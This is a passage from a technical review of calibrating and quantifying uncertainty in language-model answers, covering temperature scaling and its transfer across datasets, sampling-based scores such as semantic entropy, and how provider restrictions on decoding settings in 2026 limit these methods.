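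### Fitting assumes that the data are known

Fitting a new temperature for each dataset assumes that the operator knows what users will ask and has labelled examples of it. The choice of dataset matters because the fitted temperatures differ a good deal. With the count-based measure, Llama's fitted temperature is 1.26 on TriviaQA, 1.38 on SQuAD and 2.00 on Natural Questions. Lamb and colleagues did not try using a temperature fitted on one dataset for another.

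They answer the objection in an appendix, arguing that developers already adapt general models to particular tasks with small datasets, for instance with LoRA, and that fitting a single temperature is a much smaller adaptation. They also cite a 2020 study by Desai and Durrett as evidence that pretrained models need recalibration for each new domain.

The reply is convincing for a company whose system answers one stable kind of question. It doesn't help with a general assistant, which could be asked about anything next. If every new domain needs recalibration, a temperature fitted on earlier questions may be wrong for later ones.

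Fitting a temperature probably requires fewer labels than the 60,000 questions suggest. In a multiple-choice experiment by Shen and colleagues, about thirty labelled questions from a subject were enough for a fitted temperature to match a method that needs no labels from that subject. Free-text answers may require more, but the temperature is still the only number to estimate.

### When the questions change

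The ten-question example shows how a fitted temperature can worsen calibration under tuning shift. The fitted temperature of 2.15 suits questions on which the top option is right half the time. Suppose the model has the same logits on an easier set, where the top option is right 80% of the time. Its confidence is then 49% with the fitted temperature, which is 31 points too low, but would be 67% without it, which is 13 points too low.

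Researchers knew about this problem before they applied the method to language models. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty under distribution shift. Temperature scaling worked well on data like the validation set, but its calibration got worse as they corrupted the test images more heavily, and ensembles of separately trained networks did better.

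Most later tests on language models concern scoring temperature and measure calibration rather than AUROC. They are directly relevant to an operator who reads a score as a probability, but only indirectly to one who samples answers and ranks questions by how much the answers disagree.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, studied why fine-tuned models become overconfident. They found that examples the model already knew how to answer were the main cause, because its confidence kept growing after its accuracy had levelled off. As a baseline they fitted a temperature on validation questions from the fine-tuning dataset and applied it elsewhere. They conclude that such a temperature typically fails to improve calibration outside its own domain. Their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model are more mixed. These are some of the calibration errors, in percentage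 points:

| Fine-tuning and fitting data | Test data | No scaling | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 |
| OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge (science) | 18.0 | 15.9 |
| OpenBookQA | Psychology exams | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| HotpotQA (free text) | ARC-Challenge | 15.9 | 37.9 |
| HotpotQA | Law exams | 28.8 | 21.4 |
| Medical questions (free text) | ARC-Challenge | 6.9 | 58.6 |

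After multiple-choice fine-tuning, the fitted temperature helped only a little, both on OpenBookQA itself and on all six other test sets, which suggests a weak fit more than a failure to transfer. Wang and colleagues fitted the temperature by minimising calibration error, rather than negative log-likelihood, on the validation questions.

After free-text fine-tuning, the fitted temperature made calibration worse in 11 of 12 tests. On ARC-Challenge, the model fine-tuned on medical questions had a calibration error of 58.6 points. It was right 74% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 26 points of error. The temperature was therefore far too high and made the model much too unsure of itself. The format had changed as well as the subject. Confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities for free text, but the probability of the first token for multiple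 choice, so a temperature that suited one might not suit the other.

### Predicting the temperature for a new task

Shen and colleagues tried to get the advantages of a task-specific temperature without using labels from that task. Their method, Thermometer, is a small neural network that takes the language model's internal representation of a question as input and outputs a temperature. For a new task, they average the temperatures over a batch of questions and use the average for all of them. They train the network on labelled data from other tasks, using a loss that combines negative log-likelihood with a term that discourages extreme temperatures.

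They evaluated it with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. For each subject, they trained the network on the other 56. They also tested it on six free-text datasets from a collection called MRQA. The average calibration errors were:

| Temperature | MMLU | MRQA |
|---|---|---|
| None fitted | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| Fitted on other tasks | 0.119 | 0.071 |
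| Predicted by Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Fitted on the test task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.029 |

A single temperature fitted on other subjects more than halves the calibration error on MMLU. This transfer looks far better than the one from free text in Wang's experiments, probably because the MMLU exams all share one format and the uncalibrated model was badly overconfident on them. Thermometer gets even closer to the temperature fitted with the answers, which an operator without labels couldn't compute.

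Thermometer's advantage is smaller on more varied tasks. Its gain over a transferred temperature is within the noise on MRQA and, for the same Llama model, on 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tasks. FLAN-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model, did benefit on BIG-bench, with lower error on 20 of the 23 tasks. Thermometer also needs a range of training tasks. Its error on MMLU fell steeply as the number of training subjects rose from five to ten, then more slowly as more were added.

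In the MRQA test, Shen and colleagues apply the temperature to a version of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the options, not to the free-text answer. When these two options have nearly all the probability, temperature can hardly change how the score ranks answers. Thermometer could then make the score easier to interpret without making it better at finding errors.

### Changing the model instead

If no single temperature suits all data, another option is to train the model to need less correction. Wang and colleagues do this during fine-tuning by penalising high confidence only on examples whose content the model has already learned. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, their three variants had calibration errors of 2.8 to 7.5 points on ARC-Challenge, compared with 15.9 for the fitted temperature.

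*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CALM, which nests one optimisation inside another. The inner optimisation fine-tunes the model's weights to predict the training answers while a multiplier and a constant adjust each token's logit. The outer optimisation changes those multipliers and constants to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions. An exact solution would need second derivatives over billions of weights, so CALM approximates it with a few ordinary gradient steps.

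They tested four models that had gone through preference training. In the out-of-domain test, the training data were general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca, and the test data came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the calibration errors:

| Model | No correction | Fitted T, in domain | Fitted T, out of domain | CALM, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
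| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

When fitted on data from the test domain, a single temperature worked well on all four models and beat CALM on each. When fitted on a different domain, it helped two models and harmed the other two. OLMo's results were almost as good after the transfer, while Llama's were worse than with no correction. An operator could not have known which models it would harm without labels from the new domain.

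CALM improved on the uncorrected model in all four cases, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's fell by about two points. The results for these two models also varied considerably between training runs. Raising entropy reduces overconfidence but does not indicate when to stop. Jin and colleagues chose the training settings with the lowest calibration error among runs that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy, so the method still relied on labelled answers.

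CALM does better with many parameters than with one, the opposite of what Lamb and colleagues found. On Mistral, replacing the per-token multipliers and constants with a single learned temperature raised the out-of-domain error from 0.082 to 0.314. The findings may differ because CALM retrains the weights at the same time, whereas Lamb and colleagues left them fixed. But Jin and colleagues ran this comparison on only one of the two models whose results were unstable.

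One of their experiments does depend on sampled answers. They trained on PopQA, a set of factual questions, tested on TriviaQA, and measured the model's confidence as the share of sampled answers that had the same meaning. CALM lowered the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067. They did not include a fitted temperature in this comparison. A direct test of whether a fitted sampling temperature still works when the tuning and test data differ would fit it on PopQA, sample the TriviaQA answers at that temperature, and report AUROC as well as calibration.

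## Transfer experiments: choosing the temperature without labels from the task

An operator with no labelled examples from a task can borrow a temperature that worked on other data, pick one at random, or use a method that doesn't rely on a single temperature. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *Monte Carlo Temperature*. Drawing each sample at a different temperature came closest, on average, to matching the oracle temperature's performance. But its average lead in AUROC over a borrowed temperature came entirely from one of the four models, and with P(True) it did worse than a randomly chosen temperature.

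### How far the best temperature moves

Cecere and colleagues tested Falcon-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Falcon-40B, the only one without instruction tuning. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ (biology), and fewer from SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), which is a smaller dataset. For each question, they drew five answers to compute the scores and graded a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1. Raising the sampling temperature therefore could not improve AUROC by adding errors that were easy to detect, as it probably did in Cacioli's sweep.

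No fixed temperature was best everywhere, and the best value can change with either the model or the questions. With semantic entropy, Falcon-40B did best at about 0.6 on TriviaQA but at about 0.3 on SVAMP. Falcon-7B-Instruct did best at 1.0 on TriviaQA.

The best temperature also depends on the uncertainty score. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) reports that, for GPT-3.5-Turbo on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.58 at temperature 0.3 to 0.73 at 1.4, while that of P(True) stayed between 0.57 and 0.60. These values have uncertainties of about 0.05, so only the larger differences are meaningful. Semantic entropy and two similarity scores did best at 1.4. Cecere and colleagues' oracle is the best of five temperatures up to 1.0, so a better temperature may lie above the range they tried.

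### One temperature per sample

Monte Carlo Temperature works with any score that needs several samples:

1. Choose a lowest temperature, a highest temperature and a number of samples k. Cecere and colleagues used 0.1, 1.0 and five.
2. Space k temperatures evenly between the two limits. This gives 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0.
3. For each question, draw k temperatures from this set without replacement, and generate one answer at each.
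4. Compute the uncertainty score from the k answers as usual.

This set-up draws five temperatures without replacement from a set of five, so it always uses the same five values. The temperatures are therefore not really random, despite the method's name, and their order doesn't matter because the answers are independent. The method takes no more compute than ordinary sampling with five answers.

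Mixing temperatures can still change which question ranks as more uncertain. In the worked example from the theory section, question A has two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and question B has a favourite at 0.7 and five alternatives at 0.06 each. With all five samples at temperature 1, count-based entropy averages 0.56 for A and 0.65 for B. With the five mixed samples, it averages 0.47 for A and 0.26 for B. Mixing therefore ranks A as more uncertain, as a fixed temperature of 0.5 does, and this order is wrong if the model answers A correctly and B incorrectly.

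### Shortfalls from the oracle

To test a transferred temperature, Cecere and colleagues left out both the model and the dataset under test and chose the temperature with the best average AUROC on the remaining combinations. For the random baseline, they drew one of the five temperatures 100 times and averaged the results. They then measured the percentage by which each strategy's AUROC fell below the oracle's. The bottom row gives their published averages, and the others are averages over their individual results:

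| Score | Mixed | Transferred | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.0% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Count-based semantic entropy | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Number of distinct meanings | 2.3% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 3.1% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| P(True) | 9.2% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| All 68 combinations | 3.77% | 5.34% | 5.85% |

Mixing beat the transferred temperature in 43 of the 68 combinations of score, model and dataset, and beat the random temperature in 49. There would have been 80 combinations, but the Llama model ran behind an interface that returned no probabilities, which limited it to two of the five scores.

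Two of the results for semantic entropy show how much the averages conceal:

| AUROC | Mistral-7B on TriviaQA | Falcon-40B on SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle temperature | 0.824 | 0.768 |
| Mixed | 0.754 | 0.781 |
| Transferred | 0.735 | 0.654 |
| Random | 0.728 | 0.689 |

On TriviaQA, one temperature was much better for Mistral than the rest. Choosing a temperature at random gave an average AUROC of 0.728, while the best temperature gave 0.824, so the other four averaged about 0.70. Mixing draws only one sample in five at the best temperature, and mixing's AUROC was 0.070 below the oracle's 0.824. That is 8.5% lower, but since chance is 0.5, mixing lost about 22% of the oracle's margin above chance.

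On SVAMP, the temperature transferred to Falcon-40B did worse than a random choice, while mixing beat the oracle by 0.013, which could be noise on a dataset of this size. Mixing can beat the oracle because the oracle is only the best *fixed* temperature. Mixing did so in 13 of the 68 combinations.

Mixing's average advantage over transfer in AUROC comes entirely from Falcon-40B. On that model, the average shortfall was 2.9% for mixing and 8.6% for the transferred temperature. On the three instruction-tuned models, it was 4.1% for mixing and 4.0% for transfer. Transfer probably did worse on Falcon-40B because the procedure had to choose its temperature using only instruction-tuned models, and Falcon-40B, a base model, needed a lower one.

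Cecere and colleagues also report two other measures. The area under the precision-recall curve reflects how many of the flagged answers really are wrong, and the rejection-accuracy area is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more of the uncertain ones. These are the average shortfalls on all three measures:

| Measure | Mixed, all models | Transferred, all models | Mixed, tuned models | Transferred, tuned models |
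|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 3.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Precision-recall area | 4.4% | 8.3% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Rejection-accuracy area | 2.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

With an instruction-tuned model, mixing was better at leaving correct answers unflagged, but the transferred temperature was slightly better at raising the accuracy of the unflagged answers. An operator with such a model therefore has no clear reason to prefer mixing.

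The experiment changed the model and the dataset together, so it can't separate their effects. Most operators keep the same model while the questions change. A temperature chosen for the same model on other datasets might transfer better than these results suggest, at least for a base model like Falcon-40B.

### The claim of parity with the oracle

Cecere and colleagues conclude from their 95% confidence intervals that mixing achieves "statistical parity" with the oracle temperature for every score, model and dataset. Overlapping intervals don't establish parity, because they can also occur when a test is too small to detect a difference.

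For example, suppose Mistral got about a quarter of 1,000 TriviaQA questions wrong. Each AUROC would then have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.036, and the intervals around 0.824 and 0.754 would just overlap. The difference of 0.070 would still be significant at the 5% level, because the threshold for two independent AUROCs with these intervals is about 0.051. Both AUROCs are computed on the same questions, which should make the comparison even more sensitive.

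To show that two methods are equally good, a researcher would need to set a margin in advance, such as 0.02, then compute the difference in AUROC on the same questions and check that its whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. Mixing scored below the oracle in 55 of the 68 combinations, so the two are unlikely to be truly equal, though many of these results share samples and are therefore not independent.

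Some of the gap arises because the oracle temperature is picked on the test data, which inflates its AUROC, as in a sweep. With five equally good temperatures and sampling noise of 0.01, the inflation would be about 0.012. At an AUROC of 0.75, that is a shortfall of about 1.5%, or two fifths of the average shortfall for mixing. The inflation raises the shortfall for mixed, transferred and random temperatures alike, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Choosing the oracle temperature on half of the questions and measuring its AUROC on the other half would remove the inflation.

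### Why P(True) is different

With P(True), mixing had a larger shortfall than a random temperature in 10 of 12 combinations. The largest shortfall was for Falcon-7B-Instruct on BioASQ, where the AUROC fell from 0.617 with the oracle temperature to 0.442 with mixing. P(True) hardly worked on that model. On SVAMP, even the oracle temperature gave an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance. Without that model, the average shortfalls drop to 7.1% for mixing and 5.5% for a random temperature, so mixing still does worse.

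Cecere and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. Like Kuhn and colleagues, they put the sampled answers in the P(True) prompt, so disagreement among the samples affects the score only if the model uses it. That may explain why mixing doesn't help, but it doesn't explain why mixing hurts. This version of P(True) needs worked examples from each dataset's training set, so an operator with no labelled data couldn't use it.

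### What the experiment leaves out

The four models are old by now, and none writes out long reasoning before it answers. The largest dates from 2023 and has 40 billion parameters. Cecere and colleagues list larger models, top-p sampling and top-k sampling as gaps in their evidence.

Truncation could cancel much of the effect of mixing temperatures. With a top-p of 0.9, question B's most likely answer would be the only one left at temperatures of 0.1, 0.325 and 0.55, so three of the five samples would always be identical. The experiments also didn't vary the temperature limits of 0.1 and 1.0. Someone has to choose these limits instead of a single temperature, and an upper limit of 1.4 might have worked better for some scores.

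*SIMBA UQ* (2025) also draws samples at several temperatures, but suggests that an application could deliver only the lower-temperature answers and use the higher-temperature samples to estimate how reliable those answers are.

### Penalising repeated meanings

Raising the temperature makes all unlikely tokens more likely, including those that only change the wording. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, instead make the model avoid meanings it has already produced. At each step, their sampler computes

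log p(token) − λ × (similarity to the closest earlier answer)

for every candidate token and turns the results back into probabilities. An entailment model measures the similarity. The setting λ controls how strongly the sampler avoids repetition.

Suppose the first sample for the capital of Australia was Canberra, and the probabilities are still 67% for Canberra, 24% for Sydney and 9% for Melbourne. If λ = 2 and the similarity is 0.9 for Canberra and zero for the others, the probabilities for the second sample become 25% for Canberra, 55% for Sydney and 20% for Melbourne. Counting these samples directly would make Sydney look like the model's most probable answer. Park and Cho correct for this by weighting each answer by its original probability divided by its new one, which gives a weight of 2.7 for Canberra and 0.44 for the other two.

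The entailment model has to judge unfinished answers, so Park and Cho fine-tuned it on truncated sentences with a special marker for the missing part. They also adjusted λ during generation, because a low value lets the model repeat itself and a high one makes the answers incoherent. By default, λ rises when the similarity exceeds one third, roughly the entailment model's output when it has seen almost none of the answer.

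They computed semantic entropy from 16 answers per question. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3 8B-Instruct:

| Dataset | T = 1 | T = 2 | Diversity-steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Whether temperature 1 or 2 works better depends on the dataset, but steering beats both on all four. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.74 at each temperature and 0.82 with steering. However, Park and Cho did not test temperatures below 1 or between 1 and 2. On TriviaQA and AmbigQA, where 1 beat 2 by a wide margin for Llama, a temperature below 1 might have done even better.

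The method is slow because it must generate the answers one at a time and run the entailment model at every token. It also changes the logits during generation, which requires running the model oneself or having unusually deep access to it.

### Replacing the words that carry the meaning

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, start from one finished answer and change it on purpose. If the answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", replacing "capital" would probably produce nonsense, and replacing "Canberra" would change the claim. Three scores determine which replacement to make:

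- The attribution score measures how much a token in the answer contributes to its meaning. It comes from the gradient of an entailment model that is pushed towards judging the answer to contradict itself.
- The substitution score measures how well a candidate replacement would change the meaning in that direction.
- The importance score is the probability that the language model gives the replacement at that position.

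The method averages the three, makes the highest-ranked replacement, discards everything after it and lets the language model finish the sentence. The new answer is weighted in proportion to the probability of the replacement token, so an answer that switches to Sydney gets a weight of 0.24. For each further answer, the method returns to the original answer and makes the next replacement on the list.

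Aichberger and colleagues made the comparison with ordinary sampling unusually demanding by searching five temperatures from 0.25 to 2.0 for that baseline on each dataset. They tested both methods on four OPT models with the same formula for semantic entropy. Their method's AUROC was higher by 0.06 to 0.10 on TruthfulQA and by 0.005 to 0.009 on TriviaQA, and the two methods were within 0.005 of each other on CoQA. Even equal performance is useful to an operator without labels, because the new method achieved it without a temperature search. It also used 15% to 33% less computation, because it reuses the start of the first answer.

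On TruthfulQA, the formula mattered more than the sampling. With ordinary samples, the smallest model's AUROC was 0.41 using the equal-weight average over groups in Kuhn and colleagues' code and 0.85 using the probability-weighted formula. Semantically diverse generation then raised it to 0.92.

Aichberger and colleagues say their method needs no tuning except choosing how to combine the three scores, and that equal weights worked well. The model still needs a decoding setting to finish each sentence. In Park and Cho's reimplementation, which had to convert between the two models' vocabularies, the method averaged 0.78 across 11 combinations, compared with 0.81 for steering.

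### Reading a temperature off the entropy curve

An operator who wants to keep ordinary sampling may be able to choose the temperature using only unlabelled questions. In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) generate answers to such questions at temperatures 0.1 apart and compute the average token entropy at each. They take the logarithm of the entropy and pick the first temperature at which its curve starts to bend upwards. This is where the percentage growth in entropy per step stops falling and starts to rise. For example, if the entropy is 0.30, 0.36, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.90 at temperatures from 0.5 to 0.9, it grows by 20%, 17%, 31% and 64%. The growth rate starts to rise after 0.7, so they would pick 0.7.

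They interpret the turning point as the start of a collapse in quality, in which one bad token makes the next more likely to be bad and entropy rises much faster than temperature alone would raise it. To check this, they recalculated the entropy at high temperatures while forcing the model to follow its greedy answer, and the sharp rise disappeared.

The method picked a good temperature for combining many answers into one, the task it was designed for. On competition mathematics with majority voting, its choice was within two percentage points of the best accuracy for 12 of 13 models. On programming problems, where one correct program among the samples was enough, its choice was that close for 11 of 13. The average loss was 0.3% on mathematics and 0.5% on programming, compared with 0.8% and 0.9% for the best fixed temperature on each task. About 40 randomly drawn questions, each answered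 once at every temperature, gave a stable choice.

None of these results measure how well an uncertainty score ranks errors. Majority voting works when the right answer is the most common one for each question, while AUROC is high when samples disagree more on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right, so a temperature can be good for one and bad for the other. Du and colleagues found that the best temperature for Mistral-7B was lowest for the base version, higher for the instruction-tuned version, and highest for a version trained for mathematics. This pattern carries over to uncertainty scores on TriviaQA, where Falcon-40B, a base model, had a lower best temperature than Falcon-7B-Instruct, though those two models also differ in size.

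### Changing the prompt as well

A model can be confidently wrong at any reasonable temperature. In an example from *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 answered no, with a probability of 92%, when asked whether the rapper Jay-Z would turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is much younger. Across four paraphrases, it answered yes twice and no twice, each time with a probability above 80%. More samples of the original wording would mostly have repeated the error.

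SPUQ therefore changes the prompt and the temperature together. It can paraphrase the question, add meaningless characters such as extra punctuation, or replace the system message (the general instruction that precedes the question). It computes confidence as the average similarity between the original answer and the new ones, giving more weight to answers from prompts closer to the original. In the example, the confidence is 0.50.

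On average, this halved the calibration error across five models and four question sets. Gao and colleagues also found that raising the temperature improved calibration, but drawing it at random (from 0 to 2 for the GPT models) did not. They did not report AUROC. The results for Monte Carlo Temperature concern ranking, so this finding doesn't contradict them, but it is a reason not to assume that mixing temperatures also improves calibration.

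SPUQ does use some labels, because Gao and colleagues chose its settings by calibration error on 30 labelled questions. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, they repeated this with five different sets of 30. The original temperature was 0.7, but three of the sets led to a temperature of 1.0 and the other two to 2.0. Calibration error on the test questions was 0.08 at 1.0 and 0.10 at 2.0. Thirty questions were evidently too few to determine the temperature reliably, though the choice had only a modest effect on calibration error.

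*When can you TRUST Large Language Models?* proposes TRUST (Temperature-Related Unambiguity via Similarity Tracking) scores, which measure how similar several answers are in meaning, using only their text. The paper reports that these scores strongly outperform standard methods at detecting errors and judging difficulty. Any score of this type still depends on how the answers were sampled, so users still have to choose decoding settings.

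Each of these methods adds settings of its own:

| Method | New settings | What it needs besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo Temperature | Lowest and highest temperature, spacing | Control of the temperature |
| Diversity-steered sampling | λ and the rule for adjusting it | Control of the logits, a retrained entailment model |
| Semantically diverse generation | Weights of the three token scores | Token probabilities, gradients of an entailment model |
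| Entropy turning point | Temperature step and maximum, number of samples, an offset for the way answers are combined | Token probabilities, control of the temperature |
| SPUQ | Temperature change, type of prompt change, similarity measure | Control of the temperature if it is changed |
| TRUST scores | Similarity measure, number of answers | Nothing |

The entropy method uses an offset of zero for majority voting and 0.1 when one correct sample is enough. Du and colleagues fitted the 0.1 offset on the mathematics dataset, so it also depended on labels, but they applied it unchanged to programming. SPUQ's prompt changes can work without control over the temperature, but Gao and colleagues tuned the prompt changes and temperature together and found that each contributed to the improvement.

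## Provider documents: when the decoding settings cannot be changed

In late 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cannot choose a sampling temperature. This rules out Monte Carlo Temperature and every other method that requires setting the temperature. Users can still ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree, but only at the provider's setting. Neither model returns token probabilities, so users also cannot compute sequence probability or token entropy.

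### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

Developers who use the GPT-6 models must remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from their requests unless they turn reasoning off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* as it stood on 25 November 2026. They can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default.

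Whether a request works can therefore depend on the model's default reasoning setting. In the OpenAI forum post *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer complained that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request leaves reasoning unset, but GPT-5.5 does not.

Anthropic restricts decoding settings whether or not the model reasons. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default returns an error starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026. Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May and Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, can return the same error. As of 31 August, users of Opus 5 could turn reasoning off at high effort or below, but Anthropic still rejected the three settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos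 5.2 migration guide*, as of 4 December, developers should omit all three settings, and reasoning is always on for both models.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Log-probabilities | Can reasoning be turned off? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | No | 25 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | With reasoning off | Yes | 25 November 2026 |
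| Claude Fable 5.2 | Default only | Not offered | No | 4 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Default only | Not offered | At high effort or below | 31 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently free | Not offered | Yes | 3 November 2026 |

The entry for Sonnet 4.6 is based on a release note about watermarks. In it, Anthropic warns that the model's text may lack the company's watermark if the request sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. This implies that such requests still work.

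Anthropic's 2026 guides don't restate the default values. Anthropic's *Release Notes* from 2025 give a default temperature of 1 and record that the default top-p for all models changed from 0.999 to 0.99 on 22 May 2025. This small change can greatly reduce the variation between samples. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99.2% at each of 100 steps, with a single alternative. With a top-p of 0.999, about 55% of samples would include the alternative at least once. With 0.99, none would. An operator who had chosen a cut-off for disagreement between samples that April, and left top-p unset, could have seen the disagreement scores drop in May without changing their code.

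An intermediary can also hide the restriction. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the service silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Sonnet 5. A researcher who ran a temperature sweep through OpenRouter would get a flat curve and might conclude that the score is robust to temperature. Monte Carlo Temperature would also run without an error, but all its samples would come from the default setting.

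### Settings that developers recommend

Google was less restrictive with Gemini 3 and let users change the temperature. However, its developer guide of November 2025 strongly recommended keeping the default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause loops or worse results, particularly on difficult mathematics and reasoning.

Open-weight models also come with recommended settings, though whoever runs the model can ignore them. For Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, the developers recommended a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 with reasoning on. With reasoning off, they recommended a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and the same top-k. They warned against greedy decoding with reasoning on because it can lead to endless repetition.

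These recommendations are meant to produce good answers, but they can also change uncertainty scores substantially. Two questions from the theory section illustrate this: question A, whose answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and question B, which has one answer at 0.7 and five alternatives at 0.06 each.

| Settings | Entropy of A (nats) | Entropy of B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.99 (Anthropic's defaults in 2025) | 0.67 | 1.09 |
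| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 (Qwen3, reasoning on) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 (Qwen3, reasoning off) | 0.65 | 0 |

B is the more uncertain question under Anthropic's defaults but the less uncertain under both Qwen3 settings. In the last row, truncation removes all five alternative answers, so the model would answer B the same way every time. Real models also differ in their probabilities, but an uncertainty cut-off or ranking that worked with one provider's settings may fail with another's even if the two models are equally good.

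### Which scores remain

An operator may face a fixed temperature, an application that needs greedy answers, or missing log-probabilities. Each rules out different scores:

| Score | Provider fixes the settings | Application needs greedy answers | No log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, token entropy | Yes, with log-probabilities | Yes, with log-probabilities | No |
| Semantic entropy | Yes, with log-probabilities | From separate samples | Count-based version only |
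| Similarity scores | Yes | From separate samples | Yes |
| P(True) | Yes, with log-probabilities | Yes, with log-probabilities | Only by repeating the question |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Probes are missing from the table because they need the model's internal activations, so they suit operators who run the model themselves.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have both the first and third constraints, so the remaining methods are count-based semantic entropy, similarity scores, stated confidence and a crude version of P(True). To estimate P(True), the operator asks many times whether an answer is true and counts the replies. With ten replies, the estimate has a standard error of up to 0.16, and the replies cost about as much as sampling ten new answers.

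### Sampling at the provider's setting

An operator who cannot change the temperature can still choose how many samples to draw. If a model departs from its usual answer 10% of the time, five samples will all agree on 59% of such questions, ten samples on 35% and twenty on 12%. Drawing more samples therefore reveals rare disagreements that a higher temperature might have revealed with fewer.

Users can also still get more varied answers by changing the input, as with SPUQ's paraphrases, the image noise that Huy and colleagues added, and the shuffled options that Testoni and Calixto used. But some methods for diverse sampling are impossible on the new Claude models because Anthropic rejects requests that start the model's reply with chosen text. Aichberger and colleagues' method requires such requests, since it replaces one word of a finished answer and lets the model continue from there.

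After sampling, the operator can in principle lower the variety by squaring the share of samples in each group and rescaling the results, which imitates a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole meanings. With five samples, though, this changes the entropy ranking very little, because it reverses the order of only one pair among the seven possible ways to split the samples into groups. A three-two split has lower entropy than a three-one-one split before squaring (0.67 against 0.95) and slightly higher entropy afterwards (0.62 against 0.60).

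The delivered answer is harder to fix, because the operator cannot generate it at a low temperature. If the model samples at temperature 1, it gives the more probable answer to question A only 60% of the time. Delivering the most common answer from five samples raises this to 68%, and using 25 samples raises it to 85%. The operator can use the same samples to compute the uncertainty score.

Disagreement among repeated answers measures a model's uncertainty properly only if the answers are sampled independently. Some text watermarks replace the random draw with one computed from a secret key and the preceding words, which can make several answers to one prompt more alike than the model's probabilities imply. Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude Fable 5.1 since the model launched in September 2026, and announced on 3 November that text from Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries the watermark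 too. The release notes do not describe how the watermark works, so its effect on disagreement is unknown.

A fixed temperature of about 1 may be acceptable, since it did well in the sweeps by Hu and Huy. But those sweeps used other models, and the providers' guides contain no measurements of how well disagreement detects errors in the providers' own models.

### Reasoning as a source of variation

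A model that reasons first draws hundreds or thousands of tokens before its answer, and each draw can send the reasoning in a different direction. The entropy of the final answer then has two parts:

H(answer) = H(answer | reasoning) + I(answer; reasoning).

The first term is the average uncertainty that remains after the model finishes its reasoning. The second, called mutual information, is the part of the total uncertainty that depends on which reasoning the model wrote.

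Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning runs conclude that the capital of Australia is Canberra and 30% conclude that it is Sydney, and the model then writes its conclusion with a probability of 99.9%. The entropy of the answer token is 0.008 nats in every run, but the entropy of the answer across repeated runs is 0.61 nats. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the reasoning, so the probabilities of the visible answer would be almost useless here even if the provider returned them. Five repeated answers, however, would not all agree on 83% of such questions.

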